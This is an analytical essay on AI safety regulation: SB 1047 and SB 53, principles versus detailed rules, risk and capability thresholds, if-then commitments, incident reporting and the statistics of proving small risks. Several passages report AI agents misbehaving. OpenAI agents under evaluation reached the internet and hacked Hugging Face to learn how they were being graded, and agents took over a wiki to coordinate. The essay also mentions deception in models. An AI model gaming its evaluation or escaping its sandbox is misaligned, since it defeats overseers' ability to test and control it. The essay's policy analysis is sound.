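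Newsom rejected waiting in his veto letter, although people often cite the veto as a decision to wait. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto. In his summary, the bill mostly required any company that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing.

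Mowshowitz's argument is stronger. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to widen a law. Any partial measure, including the dozen or more narrower AI bills Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days, could make the public feel too safe. But Newsom's point about use raises a separate problem, which a wider law would make worse.

### Hazards that depend on the use

Engineers normally write a safety case for a particular system doing a particular job. They start with a hazard study, going through the design part by part and asking how each could fail. For a chatbot that handles refunds, they might list leaking a customer's address or promising money that the company doesn't owe. If a hospital used the same model to control infusion pumps, the list would be very different. An engineer couldn't write a safety case for language models in general, just as one couldn't write a safety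 case for nuclear fission without knowing whether the reactor would power a town or a submarine. On this view, a government that sets requirements before it knows how a model will be used can't know which hazards those requirements should address.

Narayanan and Kapoor have long held a related view. Their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which they list among their most important in *At a glance*, compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for harm. A model can write the same polite email for an office worker and a fraudster, and nobody could tell from the text which of them asked for it. An effective safeguard has to take account of who is asking and what happens next, and the model's developer may not have that information.

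British nuclear regulators avoid part of this difficulty by publishing general principles for how operators should look for and judge hazards, while leaving the list of hazards to each site. This approach can only partly be applied to AI, because the principles apply to a known type of installation. The nearest AI equivalents are also tied to one use. UL 4600, for example, is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

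The argument is weaker for abilities that a model brings to every job. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can do so whether the customer is a bank or a games studio. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents had no customers or commercial use yet, so a hazard study organised around commercial uses would have missed them unless somebody had counted the test itself as a use. So although a legislature probably can't list AI hazards in advance, it can still require developers to start looking for them before the product has a buyer.

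### Risks that nobody can put a number on

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), distinguishes two kinds of probability. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was already either going to hit or going to miss, and more measurements settled which. But if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10 per cent, further observation is unlikely to settle much, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it might really be zero and research could show that it is. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

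A poker player can calculate odds without past data because the contents of the deck are known. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past data nor a comparably precise model, so their published estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a law would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a possible disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The law is worth passing if the probability of the disaster without it is above 1 in 1,000. If one forecaster puts that probability at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10, legislators can justify either decision by choosing which forecast to use.

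They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so for this reason rather than because they had money at stake.

Their alternative is resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that institutions will have to react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Many of the measures they propose would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as research on risks, transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection. They also favour some that could backfire, such as encouraging companies to release open models. Open models would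 spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend these measures cautiously and are ready to change course.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded that AI is abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want a stronger justification when a government acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process.

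Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restricting access would achieve much. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Their preferred precedent is the automated tools that security researchers use to find software flaws. These tools have been far better than any unaided human for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now.

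This is a strong case against some restrictions but a weaker one for waiting. To prevent biological attacks, they recommend measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government that introduces screening to stop AI-assisted attacks is also acting before the harm has occurred. Screening also works against attackers who don't use AI and burdens fewer people, but those are reasons to prefer it over other early measures.

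Resilience also requires a lot from governments. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the US federal government as poor at the necessary work, which includes passing and funding laws and coordinating agencies. A country that relied on resilience instead of restricting AI could easily end up with neither resilience nor restrictions.

Their comparison with the asteroid is also imperfect. Astronomers had telescopes that could settle the question and knew when they needed the answer, but AI researchers have no such instrument and nobody knows the deadline. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework would stop applying after a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In November 2026, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reported a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities,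 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some researchers doubted the finding because Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the public version. Even if the finding is right, a doubled rate may not be the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind. But a government that follows his advice would want to decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop following it.

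### Aiming at the wrong thing

Governments have misjudged new technologies before, and Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime. American officials also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

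The encryption case shows a risk in settling the aim early and leaving the method until later. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but their aim was mistaken because they thought the government's ability to read messages mattered more than everyone else's need to keep them private. If Congress had written that aim into law as a general principle, flexibility about methods would not have corrected the mistake. A principle that a model must not materially help an attacker seems safer, since few people would later regret it. Even so, a developer who applied it too strictly might refuse to help defenders, who also need to find flaws in software.

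The other common worry is that regulation would burden small firms most. If complying with a safety law costs $1 million a year, OpenAI would barely notice, but a start-up with a budget of $10 million would spend a tenth of it. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that we should expect such results because governments have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Large firms object to regulation too. According to *A delicate balance*, by the law firm Linklaters, OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California".

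A legislature can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them, as SB 1047 roughly did with its $100 million threshold. But the law is then open to Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous. The legislature can't fully address both concerns, because a law that covers small models also burdens the small firms that make them.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September 2026 and said that AI needs no new laws. According to Under30CEO, a business website, he told a conference that models are complicated but ordinary software, which engineers can control with existing tools. He added that companies have no reason to ship unsafe products because they would lose their customers.

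Nvidia sells the hardware that AI companies depend on, so it has an interest in avoiding anything that slows them down. The argument itself also has problems. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world, even though the company had strong commercial reasons to avoid such a failure. Markets also give weak protection to people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, so it can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

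Other sceptics worry more about the public mood. Rikki Schlott, writing on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is suspicious of sudden populist enthusiasm for regulating AI. She described a conversation she had moderated between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark. Etzioni said he was terrified of what democracies do when fear leads them to regulate something people don't understand, and added, "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence." Yet he and Tegmark, who is much more worried about AI, both thought governments should regulate it. Fear of panicky laws is also one of Leicht's main reasons for acting sooner.

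Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI but was writing for himself in *Iron Makes Iron*, thinks fear of recursive self-improvement is producing poorly targeted proposals. Some would treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, though researchers have done this for a long time, and others would ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. He compares this to the climate movement, parts of which moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. Ball still wants one high-level principle set in advance, through laws to prevent companies from handing the development of AI over to AI with little or no practical human oversight, but he disagrees with people who want a broader principle.

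### Release as a way of learning

AI companies have a further reason not to settle everything in advance. OpenAI follows an approach it calls "iterative deployment". It releases each system while its abilities are still fairly modest, watches how people use it, fixes the problems and applies the lessons to the next one. When OpenAI finished the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, the company explained that such caution made sense if very powerful AI was going to arrive in a single jump, because earlier models would then be the only chance to practise. It had since come to expect a continuous series of improving systems, in which case people learn how to make the next system safe by using the present one.

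Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution among customers has a similar effect. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A robot like that would never be put in charge of a factory, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

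The evaluation gap strengthens this argument, because a company that tests a model for another year may learn less than one that releases it to a few thousand users for a month. Early users also find things that no principle would have covered.

The approach fails if a system behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can use other AI systems to help detect deception and can examine a model's internal workings, something a model can't do to developers. People who fear a sudden loss of control think a capable enough system would defeat those checks.

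The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter. People discovered what the agents had done and could study it while the systems were still too limited to do irreparable damage, which is how learning from experience is supposed to work. But gradual release to customers can't protect the public from a system that causes harm before its release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated when they got onto the internet. They hadn't earned trust through less important work, and nobody had decided that they were ready.

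A company can also keep what it learns to itself, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this well before the public did. So even the case for learning through release seems to require an early duty to report incidents.

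### Britain and China

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the British government said that binding measures introduced too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, once people understood the risks better. In the meantime, it asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, that had no legal force. Britain had therefore stated its principles early and was waiting only to make them binding. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that the approach was still non-statutory and that the country's AI Security Institute was building its capacity to evaluate models.

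China regulated particular AI services first and postponed a general AI law. Its regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, followed by interim measures on generative AI in 2023. The general law was still only a draft when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2025. This order suggests that officials prefer to deal with one kind of service at a time, after seeing what problems it causes. Separate rules also let them revise the rules on deepfakes without reopening an argument about AI as a whole. The drawback is that the rules may not cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular service, such as loss of control.

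Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. Britain fully met one, by having an institute to study AI. China fully met three (model registration, labelling of AI-generated content and whistleblower protection) and partly met several others. Both countries had put off a general AI law, but China's narrow rules were already giving its officials information that Britain had no legal power to demand.

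## The case for early principles and later rules

A government can make a general safety duty binding now and write the detailed rules later, as experience shows what works. From the first day, developers of the most capable models would have to keep the risk to the public at an acceptable level, but they would choose the tests and safeguards themselves and defend their choices to a regulator. Supporters of this approach agree with those who want to act early that some harms would leave no chance to correct the mistake, and with those who would rather wait that nobody yet knows enough to prescribe the methods. The approach works only if someone is able to judge the developers' choices and the government does write the later rules.

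### How much detail, and who writes it

Schuett and colleagues offer policymakers two sets of questions for choosing how detailed each requirement should be. One set helps them decide the most detail a requirement should have. The questions are whether people understand the risk well enough to trace the steps that lead to harm, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce the risk, how much companies need to know in advance what is legal, and whether companies would pursue the goal anyway out of self-interest. If the answer to the first two is no, a specific rule will probably be ineffective or needlessly expensive.

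The legislature, a regulator or a body that publishes voluntary standards could write the detailed requirements. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirements will need to change, and whose interests match the public's. It also depends on whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it and take it back.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. One is "responsible capability scaling", a policy in which a developer names the capabilities that would call for extra safety measures, tests its models for them, describes those measures, and promises to pause if it can't put them in place. They would keep the legal requirement abstract for now, because the risks are changing, capability thresholds are new, there is no agreed best practice for the tests,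 and experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capability. The law would require developers to have a policy and specify its purpose and main parts. They don't think legislators, regulators or standards bodies could write the rest, because most of the expertise is in the companies and the details may need to change faster than those bodies can work. They would therefore have regulators concentrate on reviewing the policies that companies write.

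They reach the opposite conclusion about reporting. Officials already know roughly what to ask about a model, and many developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its performance. Companies also have a reason to disclose too little, because they want to protect trade secrets. So reporting requirements can be quite specific now. Regulators can write them without much help from standards bodies, since collecting information is ordinary work for a regulator and industry has less influence over it.

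Schuett and colleagues stress that they are uncertain about the exact level of detail in each case, but their conclusions on the other seven practices are roughly these:

| Practice | Detail for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Low | The science is young, and a developer's own staff know best how to draw out what their model can do |
| Security against theft | Medium | National security experts know a lot about attackers but less about attacks specific to AI |
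| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | High for ordinary software, lower for models | Software companies have good programmes to copy, but often nobody knows how to fix a flaw in a model |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Fairly high | Other fields have standards that AI companies could adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Low | Experts disagree about which research matters most |
| Preventing misuse | Low | The best techniques keep changing |
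| Checks on training data | Low | Nobody yet knows the full range of dangers in a dataset |

Detailed rules are possible today mostly for practices that involve passing on information, and not for most of the practices that would directly make a model safer. Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they separated rules about how developers work from limits on what they may do.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely supervise how they do so, and urgently build up the regulators' own capacity. Under this heavy supervision, a developer might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before each release, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The supervision would apply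 only to frontier companies and would probably become more rule-based as good practices emerged.

### Seven assumptions and who would deny them

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

- People understand the risks of the most advanced systems poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
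- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

People who want to wait would accept the points about poor understanding and new practices, which are their main argument for waiting. Some would deny that developers' interests differ from the public's, as Jensen Huang did when he said that companies have no reason to ship unsafe products. Those who worry about start-ups would deny that developers can cope with uncertainty, but that objection has limited force against a regime that covers only a few very large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all seven assumptions and still reject the conclusion, because the seven do not include the claim that the risk is large enough to justify a binding limit.

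People who want firm limits early would probably say that regulators can't judge company practices without a number to compare them to, which is why Wasil and colleagues proposed maximum levels of risk. Supporters of a pause would also object to leaving safety methods to companies whose interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether this conflict of interest favors principles or rules. A company might interpret a principle to suit itself, but it might also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

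### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A duty to keep risk "acceptable" doesn't mean much until somebody says how much risk is acceptable. Other industries often use numbers. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think AI companies should also state such limits, but should base most decisions on capability thresholds for now.

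Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government lets AI add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year will attempt one and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, so the yearly chance without AI is about 1 in 1,000. Divided among 100 people, the government's limit lets a model add no more than 1 in a million to each person's chance. No experiment could measure a change that small, so the analysts would ask which abilities might cause it. They might choose the ability to coach a beginner through the hardest laboratory step. The model's developer would then test for that ability and add safeguards if the model had it.

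The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk limit alone to determine the capability threshold. If 1,000 people would attempt an attack instead of 100, the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. A company would also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and somebody has to weigh possible deaths against the benefits of the technology. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the limit to help set the threshold, and relying on it more directly if estimates improve.

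Errors in the estimate carry over to the capability threshold, so this doesn't solve the problem. But a stated limit makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the test results, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues give for having one. It also makes the threshold easier to revise. If intelligence agencies learned that far more people were attempting attacks, a regulator with a stated limit would know that the threshold was too lax and roughly by how much. Without a limit, the regulator would have a list of forbidden abilities and no way to tell whether it was the right one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit, since it involves risks to everyone.

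### Commitments that wait for a capability

An if-then commitment lets a developer or government decide how to respond to a danger before it exists. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through an example about weapons. He helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

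His "if" is met when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model.

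Finding out whether a model has reached that point is difficult. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then see who managed to build and release a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could test novices on similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have human experts play a future model in a chat window, to learn which steps novices most need help with. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers were using much simpler tests, such as biology questions. Answering these is easier than helping someone build a weapon, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He suggests leaving a margin by starting the safeguards when a model seems close, much as several developers did for biological weapons in 2025.

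Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to a software company's rough first release, which the company expects to improve once people use it. He thinks a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, and that trying out imperfect safeguards may be the fastest way to get there. He imagined companies experimenting voluntarily for a year or two, followed by industry standards and outside audits, with regulation possible about two years after he wrote.

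He admits that governments can't work this way as easily. A company can publish a new version whenever it likes, but every change to a law means another political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. So he suggests early laws that won't need much rewriting. A legislature could require companies to publish safety practices with broad features, such as outside audits, and let the companies decide the details. It could also fund an expert institute with limited powers, or tell courts in general terms which lawsuits to allow.

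If-then commitments have other limits, most of which Karnofsky acknowledges. They don't suit harms that build up from many small incidents, and a commitment may be written for the wrong danger. He also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, since holding back alone might achieve little, but it would free companies from their promises in the middle of a race, when they are most tempted to cut corners.

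The LessWrong forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if models ever showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done that, or nearly so, and the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument is a bit unfair to the companies, because nobody made the promise, and people have learned since 2020 that a model can deceive someone in a laboratory without being able to do much damage. But a condition this loose always lets people decide that what happened isn't what they meant. A commitment probably has to name a specific test to hold anyone to it, and setting principles early and rules later postpones that kind of detail.

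### Revision on a schedule

A legislature could promise to revisit its rules on a fixed date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, investigated how often American agencies do this properly. In what they call "planned adaptation", an agency commits in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and systematically gathers new facts for the review.

McCray and colleagues found 32 reported initiatives to revise existing rules, and only five met the definition. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they couldn't confirm that any agency had carried out the reviews. Some agencies changed their rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its old rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule. The sample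 consisted of programmes that somebody had already described as attempts at revision, so the share among ordinary regulations is presumably much lower than five in 32.

The best of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme on air pollution. In 1977, Congress added a last-minute requirement that the agency review its health standards every five years. The reviews ran late, and several began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them. Still, the agency completed reviews for six major pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed which airborne particles it measured. The early standards dealt with visible black smoke, but later studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, so the agency moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and then to those under 2.5.

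Two features of the air programme seem to explain why it worked better than the six promises. A statute set the deadline, so outsiders could sue when the agency missed it. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on particles to inform the coming reviews, so officials had new evidence to consider. An AI law could copy both features at modest cost.

It could also include an expiry date. The rule would then lapse if nobody acted, whereas a missed review would leave it in force. This gives the rule's supporters a strong reason to revisit it, but gives opponents a reason to stall. That risk seems reasonable for a named test that will soon be out of date, but not for the general duty to keep risk acceptable, which could lapse during an unrelated political deadlock.

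### Reporting what goes wrong

Revision needs evidence, and medicine has a well-developed way to collect it, called adverse-event reporting. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected harms from drugs already on the market to a central body. A doctor who sees one unexplained case of liver failure may not suspect the drug, but an official who receives 40 reports about the same drug can see a pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of drugs after approval is another of the five programmes that met McCray and colleagues' definition.

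Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a more ambitious version called adaptive licensing. A regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients for whom the benefits justify the risks. It then follows those patients through registries and electronic health records, and changes the drug's label and licence based on how they fare. An AI regulator might similarly let a developer release a model to a few thousand vetted customers, on condition that the developer monitors and reports what those customers do, and then widen or narrow access.

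Reports of AI incidents would be harder to interpret than reports of drug side effects in some ways. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but somebody who loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn that a model wrote it. A regulator also needs to know how many people used a model, because 40 incidents among a thousand users indicate a much higher risk than 40 among a billion. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can supply this figure more easily than a drug company can, but nobody can supply it for a model that anyone may download.

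Casper and colleagues include incident reporting among the 15 evidence-gathering goals on which they compared Britain and China. The full set is:

- a government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice;
- nine kinds of information from developers: registration of each frontier model, its intended uses and basic facts such as its scale, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks to society, monitoring reports after release, security measures, use of computing power, and shutdown procedures;
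- two ways to make that information count: giving it to the authorities in full and to the public in redacted form, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers;
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt incident reports.

None of these would require a developer to meet a particular standard of safety. A developer would have to document whether it had a way to shut its model down, for instance, but could truthfully answer that it didn't. Casper and colleagues expect embarrassment and lawsuits to create much of the pressure to improve safety, since few companies would want a judge to compare that answer with a competitor's. No jurisdiction they surveyed in February 2025 had given courts the power to make such comparisons. The European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United States had met one.

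One objection is that so much paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They also accept the concern that the information might lead to stricter laws or more liability, but say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that stricter laws were necessary. That seems right, and it makes these duties useful even to someone who expects the evidence to show that AI is fairly safe.

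### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is roughly this kind of law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

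The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses national and international standards and how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. Large developers must update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that doesn't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's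 *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

California's law matches much of what Schuett and colleagues recommended. Its reporting duties are fairly specific, and developers write their own safety methods. It is also close to Karnofsky's suggestion that a legislature make companies publish their practices and leave the details to them. The main difference from the full approach is that developers set their own risk thresholds. California requires each large developer to have a safety policy and follow it, but the state hasn't defined how much risk is too much.

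The California Legislature expected to learn more, and wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Such a finding doesn't oblige anyone to revisit the question, however, and McCray and colleagues' survey suggests that even explicit promises to revisit are often not kept.

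### Enforcement, expertise and follow-through

If a regulator fines a developer because its model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer can say that its tests were reasonable when it ran them, and the regulator has no agreed test to point to. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles are more expensive to enforce and can lead to arbitrary decisions. They mention British financial firms, which must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, so a vague duty can at least be applied in practice. But unfair treatment soon angers a bank's customers, whereas a developer could run an unacceptable risk of catastrophe for years without anybody noticing.

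SB 53 partly avoids the difficulty by requiring each developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises to run a certain test and doesn't, the attorney general has a fairly simple case. But a company with a detailed and demanding framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague one, so the law may encourage companies to promise less. Outsiders may also struggle to check compliance. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers black out parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must justify this and keep the original for five years.

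The regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Schuett and colleagues argue that judging a safety practice is much easier than designing one, and that regulators can consult independent experts. This is often true. An inspector can see cracks in a bridge without being able to design one. But a model's abilities can stay hidden unless somebody knows how to draw them out, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that a developer's staff are best placed to do that. So the people who know most about whether a model is dangerous work for the company that wants to sell it. An official who doesn't know enough to write a good test may not notice that the company has chosen a bad one.

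American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, from specific rules towards principles. Schuett and colleagues explain that the US military had developed the technology, so regulators at first knew more than the industry. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so the other recommendations depend on the one to build capacity urgently. If a government passes the general duty but doesn't hire the experts, it mostly leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

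The later rules may also never come. Companies produce much of the evidence that would prompt a revision, and legislators who have passed one AI law may not want another fight. Without a revision, a country that started with a general duty at least isn't stuck with obsolete tests, as a country that started with detailed rules would be. But it might still have no agreed idea of what "acceptable" means ten years later, when the models are far more dangerous. A legislature can reduce this risk while it is already paying attention, by using the original law to fund research and set a deadline for the later rules that outsiders can enforce in court.

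Much of the remaining disagreement is about four questions. The first is how much trouble-free use is enough to show that a risk is small. The second is which AI risks would give useful feedback before the damage is irreversible. The third is whether waiting does more harm than good, since a delay can allow serious harm but can also spare people years of bad regulation. The fourth is whether legislatures, regulators and companies revise their principles when new evidence arrives. Anyone who plans to start with a principle and improve it later has to assume that they do.

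## How much experience is needed to know that a risk is small

People who wait for experience hope to learn whether a risk is serious or too small to need a law. Experience can show fairly quickly that a risk is serious. Suppose a developer claims that its system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a disaster happens within the first 100 years of combined operation. The claim is then hard to believe, because a system that safe would have at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in that time. Showing that a risk is small takes far longer.

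### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. The chance of getting through n uses without a disaster is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians ask how high p could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, they draw the line where the record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

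(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 uses without a disaster, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3 in 300, or 1 per cent per use.

To show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 system-years without a disaster, where a system-year is one system running for one year. Thirty thousand separate machines could supply that in a year. But for a catastrophe that the AI industry as a whole might cause, the system is the whole industry, so each calendar year adds only one system-year of evidence.

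However long the clean record is, the bound still allows about three disasters in the next period of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by imagining an observer with no prior idea of how often a program fails. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance that the program runs another s hours without failing at t/(t + s). By this formula, a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000.

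An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those earlier reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, somebody wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe, before testing begins, that the program will last that long. Bridge builders can justify such a belief with a well-tested theory and a large safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini thought software engineers mostly could not, and in 2024 Wasil and colleagues said much the same about AI developers.

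### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy being tested, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

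Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help much, because testers tend to find the common bugs first and leave the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the equivalent calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the exact version of the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

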